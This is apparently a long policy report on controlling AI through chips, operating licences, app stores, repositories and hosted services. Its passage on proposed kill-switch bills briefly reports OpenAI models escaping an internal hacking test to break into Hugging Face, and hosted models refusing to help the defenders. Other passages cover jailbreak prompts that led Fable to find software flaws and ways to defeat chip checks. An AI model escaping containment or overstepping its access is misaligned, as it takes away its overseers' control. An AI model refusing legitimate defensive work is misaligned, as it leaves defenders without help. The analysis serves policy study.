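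The records might be harder to manage for games than for AI. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimated that an AI chip would declare ten operations a second at a kilobyte each, or 10 kilobytes a second. A game can send a graphics chip thousands of small drawing commands for every frame. At 2,000 commands a frame and 60 frames a second, a kilobyte per command would add up to 120 megabytes a second.

A compute graph shows how big a model is and how much arithmetic it does, so a chip could use the graph to enforce a size limit. But the graph can't distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one of the same design. If someone fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguards, the weights change but the graph can stay the same.

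Petrie and Aarne also considered letting software use the chip only through an approved toolkit, which could leave out forbidden operations. On a home computer, this would require another locked driver, and Nvidia accidentally disabled its own lock with a single release.

Some newer work relies less on the chip. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording the data that passes through a data centre's network and rerunning random samples on separate machines. The design needs no new chips, but it needs guards and inspectors on site, which is feasible for a data centre but not for every home with a gaming PC.

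### Training a model and running one

Training a model and running one use much the same arithmetic. A model with a single weight of 2 multiplies the input 3 by 2 and gets 6. If the correct output is 9, that is 3 too low. Training multiplies this error by the input and by a small step size, say 0.1, and adds the result, 0.9, to the weight. With a weight of 2.9, the model gives 8.7. In this example, training took only a few more multiplications than running the model.

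Training a leading model takes far more arithmetic than running a small one. The training can take around 10^26 operations. Running a model with 8 billion weights takes about two operations per weight for each token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^13 operations. The training run therefore takes as much arithmetic as about six trillion such answers. A cap on total operations could stop the training run without affecting anyone who runs a finished model at home.

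The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used this difference in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published online on 9 July 2026 (Timewell, 2026). The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The writer Scott Alexander, who worked on parts of the text, summarised it in a blog post, *Introducing Plan A*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down and move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can inspect (Alexander, 2026).

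Phones and laptops would stay outside these controls, at least at first. In a second post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander (2026) reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. Nobody could assemble those hundreds of millions of devices in secret. Small chips with slow connections also use their computing power inefficiently. The largest successful training run across multiple sites has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used dedicated AI chips.

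The plan includes measures in case this margin shrinks. If production of consumer hardware seemed on course to roughly double, governments might limit it through tradable permits, have chipmakers redesign consumer chips so that nobody can train AI on them, or do both and exempt the redesigned chips from the limit. Alexander expects this doubling in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Better algorithms could also shrink the margin. He warns that once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous model, neither country could be sure that the other wasn't hiding a few.

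Alexander's posts don't explain how a chip could draw games but not train AI. It would probably have to be physically bad at training, because recognising training is so difficult. Large training runs need fast links between thousands of chips, which games machines don't need. To comply with American export rules, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower links. DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, after its engineers adapted their software to the slower links. This suggests that a moderate handicap would not be enough, though the plan might still work because consumer chips could have much slower links than the H800.

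A single gaming card is also closer to an AI chip than Alexander suggests when he calls the two "very different". The H100, which he prices at 40,000 dollars, does about six times as many 16-bit matrix operations a second as Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, and reads its memory about three times as fast. The owner of one gaming card can still run a model that fits in its memory.

The redesigned chips might not prevent fine-tuning either. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running a model, so training once on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about as much arithmetic as running the model on three million tokens. Fine-tuning normally needs more memory than running the model, but common methods reduce this by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. A chip fast enough to run a model comfortably is therefore likely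 to be fast enough for someone to fine-tune away the model's safeguards.

Plan A would end the training of new open-weight models, but it doesn't try to stop people from running models they already have. Its proposal for consumer chips is therefore meant to protect limits on training and gives little help to a government that wants to decide which finished models people run.

### Has anyone blocked only the dangerous uses?

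One critic of strict chip controls, a specialist in AI workloads who has advised the US government on chip exports, spent months looking for a way to block only the most dangerous computations while otherwise preserving users' privacy and freedom. The critic concluded that there probably isn't one, and that the history of computing has no meaningful precedent for it.

Nvidia's limiter is a partial counterexample. It restricted cryptocurrency mining on a general-purpose chip without restricting games or scientific work, and the card didn't have to tell Nvidia what its owner was running. But mining wasn't dangerous, and a partly effective limiter was good enough for Nvidia's purposes. Miners also had to run a particular algorithm, whereas someone evading an AI rule could choose from many.

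Some devices block a particular use while leaving ordinary users almost entirely free. Many commercial GPS receivers stop giving a position above a certain height or speed, a restriction that goes back to export rules meant to keep them out of missiles. Drivers and hikers never notice it, though people who fly high-altitude balloons sometimes do. Many colour photocopiers will not copy banknotes, because central banks print a pattern on the notes that the machines detect. Neither restriction is perfect. A skilled person can, for example, build a GPS receiver without the limit.

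The critic's claim is therefore too sweeping as history, but it remains persuasive about AI. A GPS receiver has to calculate its height and speed anyway, and a copier only has to detect a deliberately placed mark. A chip running an AI model has no comparable measurement of danger, because a harmless request and a dangerous one can produce much the same workload.

The closest equivalent to the GPS limit would be a limit on the size of model a home computer can run. A chip might enforce that without recording anyone's conversations, though owners would try to disguise large models as other work. But size is a poor measure of danger, because developers keep getting more ability out of smaller models. A government would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would take harmless models away from people who had been using them.

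## Operating licences for AI chips

An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission without which a chip slows down or stops working. The chip checks only the licence, so it can be locked without any need to identify the workload.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the best-known proposal of this kind. It argues that leading chipmakers already sell most of the necessary features, and cites as evidence the mechanisms in the iPhone's chips that keep people from installing unauthorised apps. Its other examples are Google's remote checks on the chips in its own data centres and the security chips that some multiplayer games use to prevent cheating.

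CNAS mainly had export controls in mind. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers still get some through, and the American government has little control over a chip once it has left the country. A licence would give the government a way to control exported chips. CNAS argued that licences would also let American companies sell more widely, because the government could cut off a single buyer instead of banning sales to a whole country.

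### What the chip would check

The CNAS design puts a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module works in four steps:

1. It checks that the chip's firmware and software are validly signed and up to date.
2. If the rules require a licence for that chip, it checks that the licence is valid and hasn't expired.
3. If either check fails, it blocks the chip from operating.
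4. If both succeed, the firmware runs. It can then enforce limits on how people use the chip, and attest to a distant party what software the chip is running.

The first step resembles the iPhone's chain of trust but is stricter, because this module would force the owner to install each security fix, while an iPhone keeps working with an old operating system. Such a rule would have let Nvidia retire the test driver that accidentally unlocked its gaming cards in 2021.

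A licence could be a short message such as "chip 48213, valid until 31 March", signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. The chip number would make the licence useless on any other chip, just as Apple's approval for an iPhone update works on only one iPhone. The issuer could cut off a smuggled chip by not renewing its licence, without having to find the chip or send it a command. CNAS also suggested withholding licences from users who refuse a legally required check on what they are doing.

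The chip would need a reliable way to measure time, because an owner who could turn back its clock could use one licence for ever. Some later designs avoid this problem by licensing an amount of computation instead of a period of time.

CNAS added that governments could require these features in chips now and leave them unused until they were needed. That would make an AI chip a tethered appliance, like EchoStar's video recorders.

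CNAS acknowledged that the main weakness is that commercial versions of these features usually aren't built to withstand "a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware". A company that has bought a thousand smuggled chips would fit that description. CNAS therefore proposed starting with a simple licence in the firmware of chips that companies were already planning to export. The next step would be chips on which tampering leaves permanent marks for inspectors to find, and the last would be chips that resist tampering altogether. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough.

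### Later designs

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the designs that followed. One of them, "offline licensing" from the American research institute RAND, would slow a chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence runs out, enough to make a chatbot nearly useless. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre AI chip, already has counters that record how many operations it has done, and a licence could limit that number. But Nvidia built the counters for finding faults, and Ansari thinks they would be the easiest part to tamper with.

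Intel On Demand is a closer precedent for offline licensing than the iPhone. Under this scheme, Intel has sold server processors with some features switched off and charged customers to turn them on. As in Doctorow's description of an appliance, the customer already had the whole chip and paid for a signed permission to use more of it.

RAND also described a networking limit under which a chip could exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of chips approved in advance. This would stop a buyer from combining many small purchases into one large training cluster. The US Commerce Department had asked for comments on a limit of one gigabyte a second outside the group.

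Suppose two groups of chips are training a model with 10 billion weights and have to exchange 20 gigabytes of updates after every step. The H100's fast links can carry up to 900 gigabytes a second, so the exchange takes about a fiftieth of a second. Under a limit of one gigabyte a second it would take 20 seconds, which would ruin a training run with thousands of short steps. However, newer training methods exchange updates much less often. INTELLECT-1, a model of this size, was trained across several continents with an exchange only once every 38 minutes, so a 20-second wait would have added less than 1 per cent to the training time. The limit would not affect someone running a finished model on one chip.

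Petrie and Aarne's FlexHEG design puts a second processor between the AI chip and everything outside it. This "guarantee processor" monitors every instruction and data transfer, and can block them. Both chips sit in a sealed enclosure with sensors. If the sensors detect a break-in, the device wipes its secret keys and can also disable itself permanently by blowing microscopic fuses.

The sealed box lets engineers concentrate their defences in one place, but it also means an attacker needs to defeat only the box. Nobody has yet published measurements of how much passing all the chip's traffic through a second processor would slow it down. The designers are confident that some version would work, though they expect early versions to compromise on security.

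In 2025 Petrie proposed scattering thousands of small licence-checking blocks across a single chip. Each block contains a public key in unchangeable memory, a random-number generator and a circuit for checking signatures. It controls one essential piece of the chip's logic and holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts that logic, and the chip starts to produce errors.

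Each licence-checking block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker with a microscope would have to disable the blocks one by one, which would take a long time. But the blocks share a design, so a mistake in the way they check licences would let an attacker bypass all of them at once. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against an attacker who disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks a licence.

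### What engineers can build now

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table gives the ones that matter most here.

| Mechanism | Readiness | What it controls or reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Available now | Where chips are and whether anyone has altered them |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Roughly where a chip is |
| Attestation with existing commercial features | Near-term | What software a chip has started |
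| Networking limits built into the chip | Speculative | How many chips can work together |
| Hardware licences and off-switches | Needs research and development | Whether a chip works |
| FlexHEG | Needs research and development | What kind of computation a chip does |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | Who must agree before training starts |

Ansari based these ratings on published work, not tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The ratings still weaken the case for treating the iPhone as a precedent for AI chips. The H100 already checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware, and it can attest to what it is running. But RAND found that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", because Nvidia designed them for cloud companies, which want to keep customers' data apart and have no reason to attack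 their own chips.

Ansari thinks imperfect hardware would be enough if it made cheating cost a company more than obeying, and ensured that a government that attacked its own chips left evidence. Nuclear inspections work on a similar principle. This standard is reasonable for a data centre, but it depends on inspections, and nobody is going to inspect the gaming PCs in people's homes.

Time is the other constraint. Ansari cites an estimate that, once the new chips were developed, it would take another four years for enough of them to be in use. If chipmakers started in January 2027, the licences would become widespread sometime between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035.

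### Congress and Nvidia start with location

American legislation has so far focused on locating chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it in March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the Act. Congress had not yet passed the bill but was on course to do so within days. The same package would block, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

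A version of the Act published in June by the House Rules Committee (2026) gives the government a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, but it doesn't have to be able to switch the chip off. A chip could therefore meet the requirement and still run at full speed in the wrong country.

The mechanism required by the Chip Security Act may not be in the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March version, under which periodic audits at the customer's site would count as a mechanism. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that a customer who can predict an audit can move the chips beforehand. The objection seems right, and nuclear inspectors value short notice for the same reason.

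The strictest option requires the chip to answer a signal, or "ping", when it comes online. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a random number and gets a signed answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer. An owner can delay the answer to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer unless somebody extracts its private key and uses it in Singapore. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years.

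The chip industry's trade association called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But in November, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

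Nvidia's products support Foster's argument. In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software for data centres, now called Fleet Intelligence. It was optional, customers installed it themselves, and it could read information from the chips but not change how they worked. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, the software estimates a chip's location from the communication delay with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as a website can guess a visitor's location from an IP address.

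The software can also verify that nobody has tampered with a chip's firmware, but Nvidia supports this only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Older H100s, which smugglers have also traded, can report their condition, but the software can't verify their firmware.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. Ansari already seems to have been a little cautious in rating location checks as "near-term". However, a company that wanted to hide its chips could still try to interfere with the software, because it runs on the company's own servers.

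### Whether a chip works and what it runs

An operating licence controls whether a chip works and for whom, whereas the iPhone's check on apps controls which programs run. If a hospital and a gang of fraudsters each rent a properly licensed server, the hospital can run a model that reads X-rays and the fraudsters can run one whose safeguards somebody has removed. A smuggled chip with an expired licence can't run any model, including a harmless one that forecasts the weather.

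The iPhone has one lock on who can use the phone and another on which apps it can run. The first, Activation Lock, ties a phone to its owner's account so that a thief can't set it up and use it. This is more like an operating licence than the app lock is, but CNAS chose the app lock as its example. The app lock does show that a mass-produced chip can check a signature and act on the result. However, Apple's control over apps also depends on safeguards beyond the chip, including an operating system that checks every page of code, a ban on running newly written instructions, and a staff of reviewers.

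An AI chip restricts what it runs much less than a locked-down computer does. An ordinary processor in the same server sends the chip small programs and large blocks of numbers. Nvidia signs its chips' firmware, but customers can write the small programs, and nothing identifies which blocks of numbers are a model's weights. A chipmaker would have to add several features before a licence could control which models a chip runs.

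Like the Woolim tablet, the chip would first have to block any program that an authority hadn't signed. This would seriously hamper researchers, who constantly write new programs for these chips. Approving a general-purpose program for multiplying matrices would not solve the problem, because anyone could use it to run a forbidden model.

The approved inference program would then have to identify the weights as it loaded them, by calculating their digest and comparing it with a list in the licence. At 10 gigabytes a second, a device could hash all 568 gigabytes of the uncompressed DeepSeek V4 Flash in under a minute. Large models are spread over many chips, so the list would need a digest for each piece, much as an iPhone app's signature covers a digest for each page.

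The program would also have to prevent changes to the model after the check. Some fine-tuning methods produce small sets of extra weights. If the program accepted these, a user could load an approved model, pass the check, and then add a few hundred megabytes of weights that removed the model's safeguards.

Finally, somebody would have to decide which models to sign, which would be as hard as keeping an allowlist for a site that gains thousands of models a day. The licence would only deliver the list and restrict any chip that failed to update it. Signed programs and checks on weights would select which models could run.

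FlexHEG comes closest to a chip that could do all this, because its guarantee processor has access to everything that goes in and out. The processor could compare a digest of the weights with a list and record what the chip did with them. But Ansari reports that FlexHEG's designers concluded that fully automatic checking on the device is unlikely to be feasible, partly because other countries would see it as violating their sovereignty.

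A developer can already control which chips run its model by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to chips whose attestation reports it accepts. This helps protect the model from theft, but it doesn't restrict which models a chip may run. It also doesn't help with open-weight models, since anyone can download their weights unencrypted.

### Nvidia's objection

In 2025, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejected the idea, arguing that a built-in way to disable chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It listed uses of Nvidia's chips, including hospital scanners and air-traffic radar. It also dismissed the comparison with phones, on the grounds that features such as "find my phone" and remote wipe are optional and controlled by the user, and so are no model for a hardware kill switch.

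Nvidia is right about remote wipe. The owner turns it on and sends the command, so it is closer to Schoen's owner override than to an operating licence. But CNAS had cited the block on unauthorised apps, not remote wipe. That block is mandatory and outside the owner's control, and it starts from code that Apple builds permanently into the chip.

Phones have other compulsory locks. Mobile networks refuse to connect handsets reported as stolen, and some lenders can remotely lock a phone bought on credit if the buyer misses payments. The nearest precedent for cutting off smuggled chips may be Samsung's response to the looting of one of its warehouses in South Africa in 2021. The company announced that it would disable the stolen televisions when they connected to the internet, using a function it had already built into all its televisions.

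Nvidia compared a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Some American dealers already do something similar by fitting cars with a device that stops the engine from starting when a buyer falls behind on the loan. People may well think this is a bad practice.

Nvidia's H100 also accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and the owner can't remove that lock. Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software as "opt-in", but it will no longer be optional for neoclouds outside the United States. The company can still say that the software can't switch anything off. It told Reuters in 2025 that nobody, including Nvidia, could disable its chips remotely, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*.

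Nvidia could strengthen its argument by pointing out that most compulsory phone locks do little harm when they fail. If Apple's servers went down for a month, nobody could update an iPhone, but it would still start and run its apps, whereas a chip with a one-month licence would stop working. The closest equivalent on an iPhone is the seven-day permission for an app signed with a free account, and when that expires, only the app stops working. The compulsory locks on phones therefore show that a manufacturer can build a licence and that customers may put up with it, but they are little evidence of whether a hospital could safely depend on a chip that needs one. CNAS would presumably answer that it wanted licences for data-centre AI chips, and that many of the machines on Nvidia's list contain other kinds.

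Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the American government introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls. The National Security Agency designed it so that the government kept a copy of every chip's key and could listen in when it had legal authority. Each call carried a block of data that officials could use to find the right key, with a 16-bit checksum meant to show that the block was genuine. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze pointed out that there are only 65,536 possible checksums, so a user could try false blocks until one passed and then make calls that the government couldn't decrypt.

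Nvidia cites Clipper as a warning that official access creates openings for criminals. Blaze's discovery illustrates a different problem, arguably more relevant to AI chips, in which owners defeat a lock meant to restrain them. The privacy objection to Clipper doesn't apply directly to operating licences, because they needn't give anyone access to the owner's data. But licensing would still rely on a central secret, as Clipper did. Someone who stole the key for signing licences could license every smuggled chip in the world, and disabling the issuing service for long enough could stop legitimate chips from working. The issuer could also abuse its power over the chips.

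### Data-centre chips and consumer chips

CNAS wanted licences mainly for data-centre chips. It thought some limited mechanisms on consumer graphics cards might be useful if the government restricted their export, but it preferred that chipmakers make the two kinds of chip more different, so that nobody had to lock the consumer cards.

Nvidia uses the same chip design, GB202, in its RTX 5090 gaming card and in professional cards for workstations and servers, which have three times as much memory. The boundary between gaming and data-centre cards is partly contractual. The licence for Nvidia's gaming drivers forbids customers to use the drivers in data centres, although the cards would work there.

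US export rules restrict chips partly by performance. In October 2023 the Commerce Department began to require notification for exports of some consumer chips, as CNAS noted. Each chip's score under the rules is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The strictest controls start at a score of 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card can do about 660 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is about 5,280. Nvidia soon released a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with 11 per cent fewer processing cores and a score of about 4,700.

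A score like this makes some sense for training, which depends heavily on arithmetic speed. It is a poor guide to which models somebody can run at home, because that depends first on memory. The Apple laptop that runs DeepSeek V4 Flash would score far below 4,800, and no proposal for licensing Nvidia's data-centre chips would affect it.

A government would have to lower the licensing threshold a long way to cover such machines. Ansari cites a warning that doing this carelessly would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses. A lower threshold would also make ordinary owners depend on the renewal system, and even a low failure rate would slow the computers of many people who had done nothing wrong.

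## Controlling AI through app stores, repositories and hosted services

Most people get AI models from a distributor. They install an app from a store, download weights from a public repository such as Hugging Face, or use a model that runs on its provider's servers. Each distributor can refuse to supply a model, and doing so requires no new lock in the chip or the operating system. Users' remaining options after a refusal vary a great deal.

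| Distributor | Who can refuse | Who loses access | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | The store's owner, or a government that can give it orders | People in one country who haven't installed the app | Installed copies, the service's website and any published weights |
| Repository | The site, or whoever published the model | People who haven't downloaded the model | Every copy already made, and copies on other sites |
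| Hosted service | The provider, or a government that can give it orders | Any customer, or all of them at once | Only rival models, including any that their developers trained on its answers |

### Removing the app

In early August 2023, about two weeks before new Chinese rules on generative AI took effect, Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store. It told the developer of OpenCat, an app for using ChatGPT, that such services needed a government licence. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China, and the country's network filters already blocked its website, so these apps had been one of the easier ways to reach ChatGPT. The removal probably had a real effect, but mainly because the government had already blocked the website.

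Regulators who acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot app in 2025 left other ways of using its models open. In Italy the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores on 29 January, after the privacy regulator asked what DeepSeek did with people's data. In South Korea DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February at the regulator's urging and resumed them in April. In the meantime, people who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could use the website. The regulator could only advise them to be careful about what they typed. In June the data protection commissioner in Berlin reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content and left the two companies to decide what to do.

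R1, the model behind the app, remained available. DeepSeek had published the weights on Hugging Face under a licence that let anyone use them, and Microsoft began offering R1 from its own servers on the day the app disappeared in Italy. The regulators objected to a company in China collecting people's conversations, and someone who runs R1 on their own computer sends DeepSeek nothing, so the model's availability did not defeat their purpose. But a government that objected to the model itself would have achieved very little by removing the app.

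When a store removes an app, installed copies remain because the store mainly controls installation. Phone makers can go further. Google has remotely deleted malicious apps from Android phones since 2010, and Apple can revoke a developer's certificate. Even so, a chatbot app often just connects to a hosted model, which the phone's owner can also use in a browser.

### Gating and deleting weights

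Hugging Face lets publishers "gate" their models. To download a gated model, a user has to log in, share a username and email address with the publisher, and accept any terms the publisher sets. The publisher can approve everyone automatically or review each request, and only approved accounts can download the files. If the publisher later withdraws approval, the user can't download the files again.

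The website controls access to a model only at the point of download. The weights normally arrive unencrypted and with no expiry date, and an ordinary inference program loads them without contacting anyone. Unlike a chip with an operating licence, which needs its permission renewed repeatedly, a downloaded model needs no further permission to run.

A single approved user can therefore defeat a gate by sharing the files. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to a copy on BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another. Meta sent copyright notices to websites, but the copies kept spreading. BitTorrent checks a digest of each piece, a method that also helps protect iPhones from altered software, so people could confirm that the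 files they downloaded from strangers matched the leaked ones exactly.

Takedowns have similar limits. In June 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive section of the same message board. According to press reports, people had already downloaded it more than 1,000 times, and copies remained available elsewhere. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, from Hugging Face. Programs that fetched the model from that address stopped working until their users pointed them to another copy, but copies already on people's disks were unaffected.

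A takedown would have to be very fast to prevent this. The 86.7-gigabyte version of DeepSeek V4 Flash takes just under two hours to download at 100 megabits a second. If a popular model stays online for a day, many people in many countries will have it.

Removing a model from a repository can still keep it from some people who aren't looking very hard. Apps such as PocketPal search Hugging Face directly, so a model removed from the site also disappears from their search results. Some users would pick whatever model came up instead, much as the Chinese web users Zittrain described went to another site when a page failed to load. Those who wanted that particular model could try Alibaba's repository, ModelScope, where an American order would be hard to enforce.

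### A model the user never holds

The provider of a hosted model has more control over it than Apple has over an iPhone. An iPhone's owner has the whole machine, including the code that checks signatures, and can spend months looking for a bug in it. Users of a hosted model have no access to the machine that runs it, so the provider can control the model without signatures.

The provider of a hosted model can intervene at several points in each request. It first checks the account, which may include a name, a payment card and a rough location. It can then store the text, run it through a filter, pass it to whichever model it chooses and check the answer before sending it. It can also replace the model overnight or withdraw it.

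"Jailbreaking" can mean getting past the restrictions on a phone or on a hosted AI model, but the results differ. Jailbreaking an iPhone removes Apple's restrictions, so the user can run other software until an update or a restart undoes the change. A hosted model is jailbroken with a prompt that gets past its safeguards, and the provider can find that prompt in its logs and block it for every customer at once.

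In 2008, Zittrain argued that software offered as a service over the internet has the same faults as tethered appliances, because outsiders can do less with it and governments can regulate it more easily. Google, for example, let other websites build on its maps but gave each developer a key that it could revoke at any time for any reason. AI companies now issue similar keys to developers who build products on their models.

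Zittrain also mentioned people who had bought videos from Google and lost access to them when it closed its video store. People can keep using an old program after its maker abandons it, but they may not be able to keep using an old version of a service. ChatGPT users lost access to GPT-4o in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. Their complaints led OpenAI to restore the old model within days, but only for paying customers.

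One objection to Zittrain was that hosted services didn't make PCs any less open. The law professor David Post had written that 400 million open PCs are no less useful to inventive people when there are also 500 million locked-down video recorders. Zittrain replied that if everything people wanted came through a browser, they might stop caring what their PCs could do and then buy machines that ran only a browser.

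Doctorow's talk about the war on general-purpose computers drew a similar reply. *Not a war on computing*, published by EFF-Austin, a Texas digital-rights group of which he had been a director, denied that there was any such war, since the industry depended on fast, adaptable processors. It predicted that storage and heavy processing would instead move to the "cloud", meaning other people's data centres. One early sign was Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which did much of its work there. The reply argued that this had advantages, because someone who lost a laptop could log in on another and still have everything, but warned that centralising personal data "favors the oppressor and the marketer".

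For AI, this forecast has been more accurate than Doctorow's. People adopted hosted models without anyone locking their PCs, because the best models were hosted and few people own a machine that could run anything comparable. But PCs have also stayed open, so although a provider has almost complete control over its own model, it can't stop a dissatisfied customer from switching to an open-weight one.

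### The ban on Claude Fable

In June 2026 the US government used this kind of control on one of the most capable models then available. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and had given a small group of partners working on cyber defence a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order.

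The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, as Fortune (2026) also reported. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable was unavailable the same evening, whereas EchoStar had 30 days to disable its customers' video recorders.

The shutdown was fast, but it cut off every customer to enforce a ban on only some of them, because a provider may know a customer's email address and card number without knowing their citizenship. Better identity checks would fix this, but every customer would then have to show a passport or something similar to use a chatbot.

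The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. These included Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights. Every model in the comparison could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order withdrew an ability that people could still get by downloading a free model.

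The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic reported that the filter blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and sent blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic was already keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. Customers could not keep the version from before the ban, which had a less sensitive filter.

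Foreign customers had alternatives. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders, as Lawfare reported. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The ban gave people outside the United States a good reason to prefer a model that nobody could switch off, but it didn't cause these releases, which must have been in preparation beforehand.

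The government didn't need a law about AI. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concluded that it had most likely relied on a 2018 export law, which lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never one this broad. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic objected to the procedure, but wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

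### Bills to block or shut down models

*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, July 2026) reported on a US House bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. The hack was the break-in at Hugging Face by a group of OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from an internal test of their hacking abilities. The defenders had turned to GLM-5.2 because hosted models refused to help.

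In September, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A developer could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relied on a Reuters report. The bill would cover only the most capable models and would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The negotiators hadn't published a text and were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

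For hosted models, either bill could give the government a clearer way to do what it did to Fable. For open-weight models, the effect of an order depends on when it comes. Before publication, the developer has the only copies, so a power to block release could work as well as it would for a hosted model. After publication, the developer could delete its own copy and stop offering the model online, but a kill switch could not disable the copies on other people's machines, because the developer has no connection to them.

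Zittrain suggested that a court can be more generous about letting people distribute something if it can easily withdraw it later. Similarly, a government can allow a hosted model, watch what happens and change its mind, but with open weights it has to decide in advance, from tests alone. This is a reason to test an open-weight model more thoroughly than a hosted one with the same abilities, though it doesn't show how dangerous a model must be before the government should step in.

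Neither bill would do much about a model published in another country. Moonshot, for example, doesn't need the US government's permission to publish a model in China. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough for the Senate bill to cover.

### The dispute over open weights

Moonshot uploaded its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. According to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), even sceptics rated it about level with the best public models of early 2026. Six days after the upload, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building K3 by "distilling" Fable, which means training it on large numbers of Fable's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials also suggested they were about to impose export controls on Chinese open models,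 and that the industry campaigned against the idea.

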